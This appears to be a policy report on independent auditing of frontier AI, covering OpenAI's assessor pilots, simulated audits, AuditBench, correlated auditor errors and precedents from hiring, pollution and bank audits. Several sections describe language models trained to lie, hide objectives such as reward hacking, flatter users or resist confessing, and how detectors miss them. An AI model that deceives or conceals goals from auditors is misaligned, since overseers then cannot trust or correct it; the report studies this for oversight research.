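The programme is also short by the standards of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Its September paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's six-week assessment will produce a snapshot. Apollo's four months are closer to continuous assessment, but both projects are pilots with an end date, and OpenAI can change its training methods after the assessors leave.

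### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reasons

On September 12, after Anthropic made its pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" too. The November announcement did not mention this promise and presented the agreements as a way of meeting OpenAI's commitments under the looser White House Accord. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly met the Accord but not Altman's promise, and was glad it had invited credible assessors without being forced to. Korbak was more critical, calling the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

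The critics are right that the access is not employee-like. People OpenAI counts among its embedded assessors say so, and an employee can normally talk to colleagues without putting them on a list. It is less clear that OpenAI has abandoned the promise. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The planned follow-up with Transluce is some evidence for that.

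OpenAI's other reasons vary in strength. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for important and timely safety claims. A small team with access to everything could spend four months getting lost, which is a reason for the assessor to choose a narrow question, but not for the company to choose it.

Security is a better reason for narrow access, since each additional system that outsiders can open gives thieves another way in. But the assessors work on site using OpenAI's devices, which reduces the risk, so security supports broader supervised access as much as narrow access.

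OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave confidentiality and factual accuracy as the reasons for reviewing assessors' work. Under the contract terms quoted in that post, assessors needed written approval before publishing and had to keep anything they learned from an unreleased model confidential. The terms themselves were also confidential, so an assessor needed permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to. Apollo now has a right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is real progress compared with 2025. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential.

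OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, which is one of seven principles it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give companies this time because publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a model tends to deceive its developer. OpenAI might need months to correct that, or might not know how, and meanwhile other developers using similar training would benefit from hearing about it. A fixed deadline for publication would solve most of this problem.

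The limits may already be affecting the results. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so, and researchers at Nightingale also doubted that Apollo could reach a definite finding. Apollo's terms let it publish an "undecided" verdict and explain which restrictions led to it. The public would learn something about OpenAI's terms from such a verdict, but it would not be evidence that the models are safe.

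## Experiments on the access, data and compute auditors need

Nobody knows how much access a given audit question requires, which makes Apollo's complaint about its narrowed access harder to assess. Auditors usually ask for more access than developers offer, and for years neither side had many measurements to support its position. Researchers have begun to collect some by building models with known flaws and testing how well auditors with different resources find them.

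### The 2024 argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors with only black-box access will miss too much. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models had little more than that at the time. A black-box audit can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but can't rule the failure out, because nobody can try every input.

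With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities that its safety training has suppressed, or search its internal activity for particular concepts. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. The auditor can only collect examples by reading replies. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity would be much stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

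The paper also argued for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. This part of the argument has held up especially well, since METR learned from a private report how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold. To protect secrets, it proposed letting auditors run any analysis on the developer's servers but not copy the model. But the paper surveys techniques and does not measure how much more an auditor finds with each kind of access.

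### How the simulated audits work

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what auditors need by simulating audits. They chose something for the auditor to find out about a model and a way to score how well it did. They then trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to act as the auditor. They trained it on examples with known answers and tested it on examples it had not seen.

They repeat this while varying three resources. Access is how much of the model's internal activity the probe receives, from the final answer back through the layers that produced it. Data is the number of queries to the model. Compute is the size of the probe, counted in parameters, the numbers it adjusts during training. They run each combination 64 times with different random choices.

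Finally, they draw lines connecting the combinations that perform equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more data. If deeper access never moves the auditor to a line with better performance, it is useless for that task.

| Task | Models audited | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
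|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

For fairness, the score is the estimate's average error. For the other two tasks, it is AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated answer) as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

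### Fairness gaps and manipulated answers

A fairness gap here is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier approved 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, the gap would be 0.15. The researchers trained their 1,650 classifiers on artificial data, rewarding large gaps in some and penalising them in others, to give the probes a wide range of gaps.

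Data and compute mattered more than access. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, using more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is an average of the model's outputs, which even a black-box auditor can see. An auditor checking for this kind of discrimination could reasonably give up access to the internals in return for more queries.

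The results were almost the reverse for manipulated answers, where a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the switch hard to spot by choosing a similar input that the model classified the opposite way with about the same confidence. Probes that received only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries.

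On average across all amounts of data and compute, the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is still weak, though that average includes probes trained on a single query per model. More data hardly helped beyond about 100 queries.

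The researchers also tested a careless form of cheating, in which the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite prediction and ignored the model's confidence. Access to the raw score was then enough for near-perfect detection. How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on how carefully the developer cheats, which the auditor can't know when negotiating the contract. The simulated developer never fabricated internal activity to fit the original query, though a determined developer might try.

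### Lies in four language models

The lie-detection task used Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In each, a user asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model otherwise gets that statement right. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

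Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the average score, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor could therefore get most of the benefit from one layer, which is encouraging for developers who worry about their secrets. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case, so these results are weak evidence about harder tasks where an auditor might need far more compute.

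The next table compares an auditor with plenty of data to one with little data but access to a hidden layer. The scores are averages for the largest probes.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, with one hidden layer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 |
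| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 |

If the auditor can see word probabilities (the probability the model gave each word of its reply), 30 times as much data more than makes up for not seeing a hidden layer on Mistral and just about makes up for it on Gemma, but falls far short on Qwen. On all four models, an auditor who sees only text does worse with 3,000 transcripts than with 100 transcripts and a hidden layer, although the difference on Gemma is tiny. A regulator who used the Mistral results to decide how much data can substitute for access would get it badly wrong for Qwen. More varied data might have helped more, since the 3,000 transcripts covered only a few hundred statements and the largest samples mostly repeated statements the probe had already seen.

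The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. When a model chose a wrong multiple-choice answer to hide its knowledge from a user with harmful intentions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. For probes with hidden-layer access, more training data slightly worsened the average results on new kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie.

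This is the most important result for audits of frontier models, because Apollo has no labelled examples of OpenAI's models lying without being told to. It would have to train a detector on lies that somebody asked for, and a score of 0.99 on those would give it false confidence.

### What the simulations leave out

All three tasks have known right answers, which the researchers needed to train and score the probes but which real auditors seldom have. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five numbers as input, and even the language models are small compared with frontier systems. The contour lines also overstate what a real auditor could achieve, because each point shows the best of 64 runs on the test data, and an auditor could not tell in advance which run that would be.

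Auditors also cannot use a probe to ask new questions after a surprising answer, read an incident log or interview an engineer. The claim that auditors can trade one resource for another therefore applies best to narrow statistical questions. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, more computing power would not have let METR run experiments on the main model.

The contour lines show quantities, so an auditor also needs prices to find the cheapest audit. If a labelled transcript costs $10, 2,900 extra transcripts for Mistral would cost $29,000 and do slightly more good than access to the hidden layer. They would be the better buy if setting up secure access to that layer cost more than $29,000. For Qwen, no number of transcripts in the range tested would do as much good as access to the hidden layer.

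### Auditing games with people and with AI

An auditing game is closer to a real audit. One group trains a model to have a secret flaw, and other teams investigate without knowing what it is. In 2025, Anthropic ran one on a model it had trained to conceal an objective related to reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not.

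That supports the case for access, but one game with four teams is weak evidence. Giving auditors a model's weights is also very different from giving them its training data. If it was the training data that revealed the objective, the game supports outside-the-box access more than access to the model's internals.

*AuditBench* is a larger test that uses AI investigators instead of people. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, an agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. This standard is generous, because an auditor who reported nine false alarms with every real finding would soon lose credibility.

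With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent and needed only black-box access. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. None of the white-box tools did as well as the best black-box ones. On the versions trained most thoroughly not to confess, the white-box tools on average gave the investigator slightly worse results than chat alone did.

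In one case, a white-box tool helped but did not justify the access it needed. The investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Two of the black-box tools raised that to 15 of 16.

These results are consistent with the 2025 game. The investigator never had the training data and often misused the tools it did have, for example by following false leads or failing to turn a good clue into the right guess. Sheshadri and colleagues think this problem may shrink as agents improve. For now, giving auditors access they don't know how to use can waste their time.

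### Proposed levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give auditors "appropriate" access. To make that term concrete, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Business days |
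|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, raw chain of thought and versions without safeguards | Topics in the training data; list of safeguards | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including word probabilities and fine-tuning | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal reports and test transcripts | More than 20 |

Even the lowest level requires more time than auditors often get. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the audit, which would limit the burden on developers. They think developers could already offer AL2 without much security risk.

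Charnock and colleagues write that the different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutable, whereas Goyal and colleagues write that resources can be. The two groups partly agree, because Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access or better information can partly make up for a short audit. Their example of something auditors can't replace is white-box access, which makes it easier to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Similarly, when answers were manipulated, no number of queries helped a probe that saw only predictions. More data helps when an auditor's evidence contains at least a faint trace of the flaw; otherwise, the auditor needs a different kind of evidence.

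The levels are based on earlier papers and expert discussions rather than experiments. Fixed packages of access would suit some audits badly. For example, a fairness audit at AL3 would expose many secrets for little benefit. Charnock and colleagues therefore let developers mix levels, but a developer could use this to leave out an item the auditor needs.

### When the auditor and developer rely on the same model

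AI can save auditors a lot of labour. The *AuditBench* experiments involved more than 11,000 investigations, more than any group of human experts could have done. Human teams also can't repeat a game once they know the answer. METR has done much of its reading with AI, including models that Anthropic supplied for free. But if the developer used the same model in its own safety checks, the auditor and the developer may miss the same flaws.

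The size of this risk depends on how often each side misses a flaw and how much their misses overlap. Let pA be the chance that the developer's checks miss a flaw, and pB the chance that the auditor's do. The chance that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both sides miss exactly the same flaws. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this relationship to describe an AI auditor and the AI system it audits.

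If each side misses 10 percent of flaws and their misses are independent, 1 percent of flaws get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this adds 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5 percentage points, and 5.5 percent get past both. Out of 1,000 flaws, both sides would miss 55 instead of 10.

Adding more auditors that use the same model does not help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey statistics, under which n auditors with correlation ρ count as n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors count as about 1.8 opinions, and adding more never brings the total above two. More broadly, they argue that an auditor can be independent of a company's management and money and still depend on its technology.

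Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors.

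*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how pairs drawn from 15 open models judged the same claims, using simple probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs, so an auditor would do better to choose an accurate model than merely a different one.

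Under the formula, lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of using a more independent model. If an auditor replaced a model that misses 10 percent of flaws, at a correlation of 0.5, with one that misses 40 percent, at a correlation of 0.1, about 5.5 percent of flaws would still get past both sides.

These experiments had models judge fixed claims. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may overlap more when one model reviews what another has written, which is closer to what an auditor does.

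They also offer a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The auditor asks two models separately, for example, whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both say only that 61 is larger, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. Models that rarely contradict themselves can therefore pass while sharing many errors.

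People who redo important checks can catch some of the remaining flaws because they don't share the model's training or software, although people and models may find the same flaws hard to see. An auditor who saves time by using the developer's model should spend some of that time having people reread a random sample of the records, including those the model marked as harmless.

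## The pymetrics audit and the Gujarat experiment on auditor pay

A company can influence even an auditor who has all the access and computing power they need. It can help choose the questions so that the auditor never looks at the weak spots, or it can pay the auditor, giving them a reason to be lenient. Two older cases help separate these influences. In 2020, the hiring-software company pymetrics agreed with a team of academics on what an audit of its product would cover. In an earlier experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had no say in the questions, and economists changed who chose and paid the auditors.

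### What pymetrics and its auditors agreed to examine

pymetrics sold software that screened job applicants. An employer's best staff, typically 50 to 100 people, played twelve games based on psychological studies, and pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played in a similar way. The company said that every model it released met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, the group with the lowest pass rate must pass at least 80 percent as often as the group with the highest. If 50 percent of men pass, for example, at least 40 percent of women must pass too.

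Researchers at Northeastern University tested that claim in the summer of 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, called their work a "cooperative audit", because the auditors were outsiders but the company gave them privileged access. They asked five questions:

1. Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two gender groups and five racial and ethnic groups?
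2. Did the models use applicants' gender or race as an input?
3. Could someone get an unfair model past the test by supplying corrupt or biased training data?
4. Could an employee release an unfair model, by mistake or on purpose?
5. Did pymetrics prepare its data in a way that made the test misleading?

All five questions are based on the company's definition of fairness. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule, the choice of groups or the decision to test for bias only after training. They also did not examine whether the games measure anything that matters for a job, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

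The auditors and pymetrics also agreed to leave out combined groups, such as Black women. In an invented example, 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the model passes 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 35 Black women. Women pass 85 percent as often as men, and Black applicants 85 percent as often as white applicants, so both comparisons meet the rule. But Black women pass only 70 percent as often as any other group. pymetrics had been interested in studying combined groups, but regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model for the sake of these groups could have led to a legal dispute.

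### Access, money and the right to publish

pymetrics gave the auditors source code, internal manuals and eight of the notebooks in which its data scientists built models. Seven of the notebooks came from real client projects, and one of those included the project's data. pymetrics chose the notebooks itself, five of them at random, and the auditors assumed that it had done so honestly. They also watched an employee build and release a model, which gave them some evidence that the notebooks were typical.

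According to its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid $104,465 in three equal instalments. The money went to the university as a research grant, and Wilson and colleagues reported that all of it arrived before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold it over a bad result. They defended taking the money by arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, people without other funding could not be auditors, and graduate students would end up working for nothing. This is a fair point, because few university researchers have donors like those who make it possible for METR to refuse fees.

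pymetrics had 30 days to read a draft before publication. It could have proprietary information removed and have its repairs described in the report, but it could not otherwise edit or block it. This gave the auditors a much firmer right to publish than METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol six years later. The contract, the budget and the final report, with one section redacted, are all on Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits* page. Brundage and colleagues think that publishing the terms in this way may improve audits that companies pay for.

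The same page states that pymetrics did not know in advance which tests the auditors planned, but the published work plan shows that it knew about at least one. The plan describes training models on data from groups of all or almost all white men, to see whether pymetrics' process could still correct the bias.

The auditors found that the code applied the rule correctly and that the models did not use gender or race as inputs. They tried to get a biased model past the test and failed. The software did not prevent an employee from releasing an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought these steps gave reasonable protection. Some groups had more missing game data than others, but this made little difference to the fairness results. The auditors could not directly check whether the people in the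 test data resembled real applicants. They concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to these limits.

### The objection to shared questions

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) objected that pymetrics had compromised the auditors' independence by helping to frame the questions. They also warned that companies can use even a well-executed audit to disguise deeper failures.

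The objection concerns what people will take "passed" to mean, and does not show that any of the findings were wrong. An employer who hears that pymetrics passed an independent audit may well assume that the games identify good workers, which the auditors never examined. The contract also let pymetrics name the university in a press release about the audit before there were any findings. Four of the eight people who wrote the paper worked for pymetrics. They did not write or alter the audit's methods or results, but they contributed to the discussion section, which recommends cooperative audits to other companies.

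The auditors deserve credit for publishing their list of exclusions, which let critics see exactly what was missing. They also argued that the audit worked largely because pymetrics had already written down practices that someone could check. But this means a company can prepare for a cooperative audit by documenting what it does well and agreeing to be tested on that. No rule about payment would prevent this. OpenAI paid METR no fee for investigating the Hugging Face break-in but still limited the questions.

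### How factories bought good reports in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied an audit system that Gujarat's High Court had set up in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit an audit every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured a set list of pollutants and sent a standard report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

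The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The audit system therefore made auditors less likely both to find problems and to report them.

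Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment, starting in 2009, on all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants in the ordinary system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. This was enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
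3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some plants in the ordinary system so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

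| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | about 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne-particle readings that repeat checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors put nearly three quarters of their particle readings just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The repeat checks found that 59 percent of these plants were over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7 percent.

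Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came from the new conditions, not simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the ordinary group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1 percent of readings are capped, though the researchers had evidence that the high readings were genuine.

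The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More truthful audits mainly changed the behavior of plants that risked a serious penalty.

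Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including extra monitoring and new pollution equipment, and produced benefits worth $7,300 per plant. They called the figures "far from definitive", partly because they had counted only the equipment costs of reducing pollution.

### Why the experiment supports only the whole package

Every plant in the reformed group got the same set of changes, so the experiment shows only their combined effect. The researchers had too few plants to test each change in a separate group.

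They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without repeat checks, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business, no matter who paid them. A randomly assigned auditor could not do the job properly if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

Two findings provide some evidence about the effects of individual changes. The pollution levels reported by auditors in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Auditors in the ordinary system also reported more accurately after a recent repeat check. Both findings are weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers did not randomly assign accuracy pay to some plants and not others, and something else may have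 changed at the same time.

Raji and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid the auditors instead of the audited firm. But the experiment made four changes together, so its result does not show that changing who pays is enough. They also have other evidence that the choice of auditor matters, including studies finding that car owners favour lenient inspectors when they can choose.

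### What carries over to AI

In 2015, Gujarat's regulator adopted guidelines that required random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which helped fund the study, credits local conditions for part of this success. Courts already oversaw pollution regulation in Gujarat, and the factories and auditors agreed that the old system was not working. There is no such agreement in frontier AI, and no one knows how often its auditors soften their findings, so the 29 percent figure can't be applied to AI audits.

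Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the plants, and more firms wanted to join the reformed group than it needed. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. A random draw could assign biosecurity experts to investigate deception. A regulator could limit the draw to auditors with the right specialty, but there might be only one or two.

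Auditors also need time to learn how an AI developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, but the auditors may then become too friendly with the client. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

The repeat checks are harder to copy in AI audits. Two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar answers, but METR's time horizon for Sol varied more than twentyfold on the same runs, depending on how METR counted cheating. If an AI auditor's pay depended on matching a second auditor, the first would have reason to guess what the second would conclude, and would lose money for an unusual but correct finding. Paying for accuracy makes more sense for narrow facts, such as whether a monitor was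 running on a given day.

Auditors could also be checked by planting a known flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Auditing games with deliberately flawed models already test whether auditors can find a problem. If auditors believed the model was real, these games could also test whether they would report the problem. But someone would have to build a convincing model, and the developer would have to keep the secret.

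Changing who pays would do less for an auditor like METR, which takes no fee but works only where developers invite it. This arrangement is close to the partial reform that Duflo and colleagues expected to fail, in which the client no longer pays the auditor but still chooses it. For unpaid auditors, having someone other than the developer choose the auditor and getting computing power from an independent source would matter more.

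Even that would work only if developers had to accept the auditor. Factories in Gujarat risked closure if they did not submit an audit, yet roughly three in ten submitted none in a given year, some because they claimed to be exempt.

### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay, regulators could run a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. A system could also combine several of these. They do not recommend any one model because there is so little evidence, and they cite the Gujarat study as one of the few exceptions. They wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

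They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. But this applies only to losses it would have to cover. Insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that has excluded a risk has little reason to pay anyone to study it. A disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer would also matter less to it than to the public.

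Businesses that buy AI would care whether it is reliable in their own work. A hospital might pay to find out how often a model gives wrong medical advice, but it has less reason to pay for an investigation of how the developer uses unreleased models internally. Investigations of that kind would need money from a levy or a public fund.

A levy could be small. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue that paid 0.1 percent would contribute $10 million a year, enough for up to ten audits at $1 million each, the low end for Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level. An industry body or an independent organisation could manage the money. If the developers controlled the industry body, they would still choose their auditors, but as a group. An independent fund that chose the auditors and set the questions would reduce the developers' influence over both.

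## Bank examiners and aircraft inspectors who work inside firms

US bank supervision works somewhat like an independent audit fund. National banks pay fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal regulator, and the OCC chooses the examiners. At the largest banks, some examiners work on the premises all year. Dario Amodei cited this precedent when he offered outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic. In aircraft certification, by contrast, the manufacturer's own employees carry out many of the government's checks.

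### What resident examiners can do

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide supervision of US banks among themselves. Their examiners read loan files and board papers, question staff and test the bank's estimates of its risks. They rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 under a system called CAMELS, which covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market changes. When they find a serious weakness, they tell the bank to fix it and check later whether it did.

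Examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Anthropic, by contrast, could decline METR's requests for information.

Regulators can also act on what examiners find. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law specialist at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that they can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers or, in extreme cases, close it (interview summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026). Hill thought that if a company can select its evaluators, control what they see and ignore their conclusions, they would look much like an internal compliance department. Bank regulators refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, so SE Gyges overstated the contrast by writing that they will send bankers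 to prison.

Bank examiners are less free to publish than METR, because their findings and ratings are confidential and even the bank may not release them. They can still be effective because their agency has the power to act on what they find. METR has no such agency behind it and depends on publicity for its influence, so it lost more than an examiner would have when Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

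### Whether close supervision makes banks safer

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that banks that received more attention from Federal Reserve supervisors held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but grew as fast and earned as much as similar banks that received less. Supervisors spend the most time on large and troubled banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful. The paper instead relies on the fact that supervisors in each Federal Reserve district give extra attention to the district's largest banks, so a bank that ranks near the top of its district gets more of their time than a similar bank in a district with bigger ones. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser all worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in that finding.

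A study of savings institutions in the 1980s reached a similar conclusion. In 1983 a regional supervisor moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, most of its supervisory staff stayed behind, and examinations fell sharply. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that institutions in the region then took more risks, grew faster and became more likely to fail. The move had little to do with how risky the institutions were, so this is good evidence that reduced supervision caused these changes.

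Both studies measured the amount of supervision, but neither tested whether examiners do better when they work inside the bank. The studies are therefore weaker evidence for embedding AI auditors in firms than for giving them more time.

Which agency supervises a bank also matters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared federal and state examiners' ratings of the same state-chartered banks, many of which the two examine in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Even under government oversight, a bank can sometimes switch its main supervisor by changing its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, when it left the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the financial crisis.

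Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and had not pushed hard enough to get the ones they found fixed. DeAngelo's formula covers the chance that an auditor finds a problem (d) and reports it (r), but leaves out the chance that someone then makes the firm act (a). The chance that an audit leads to a repair is d × r × a. If d is 0.8, r is 0.9 and a is 0.5, only 36 percent of serious problems get fixed.

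### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up within their own organisation. The need for broad consensus on decisions weakened strong findings. One person he interviewed had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire experts willing to disagree and to encourage them to do so.

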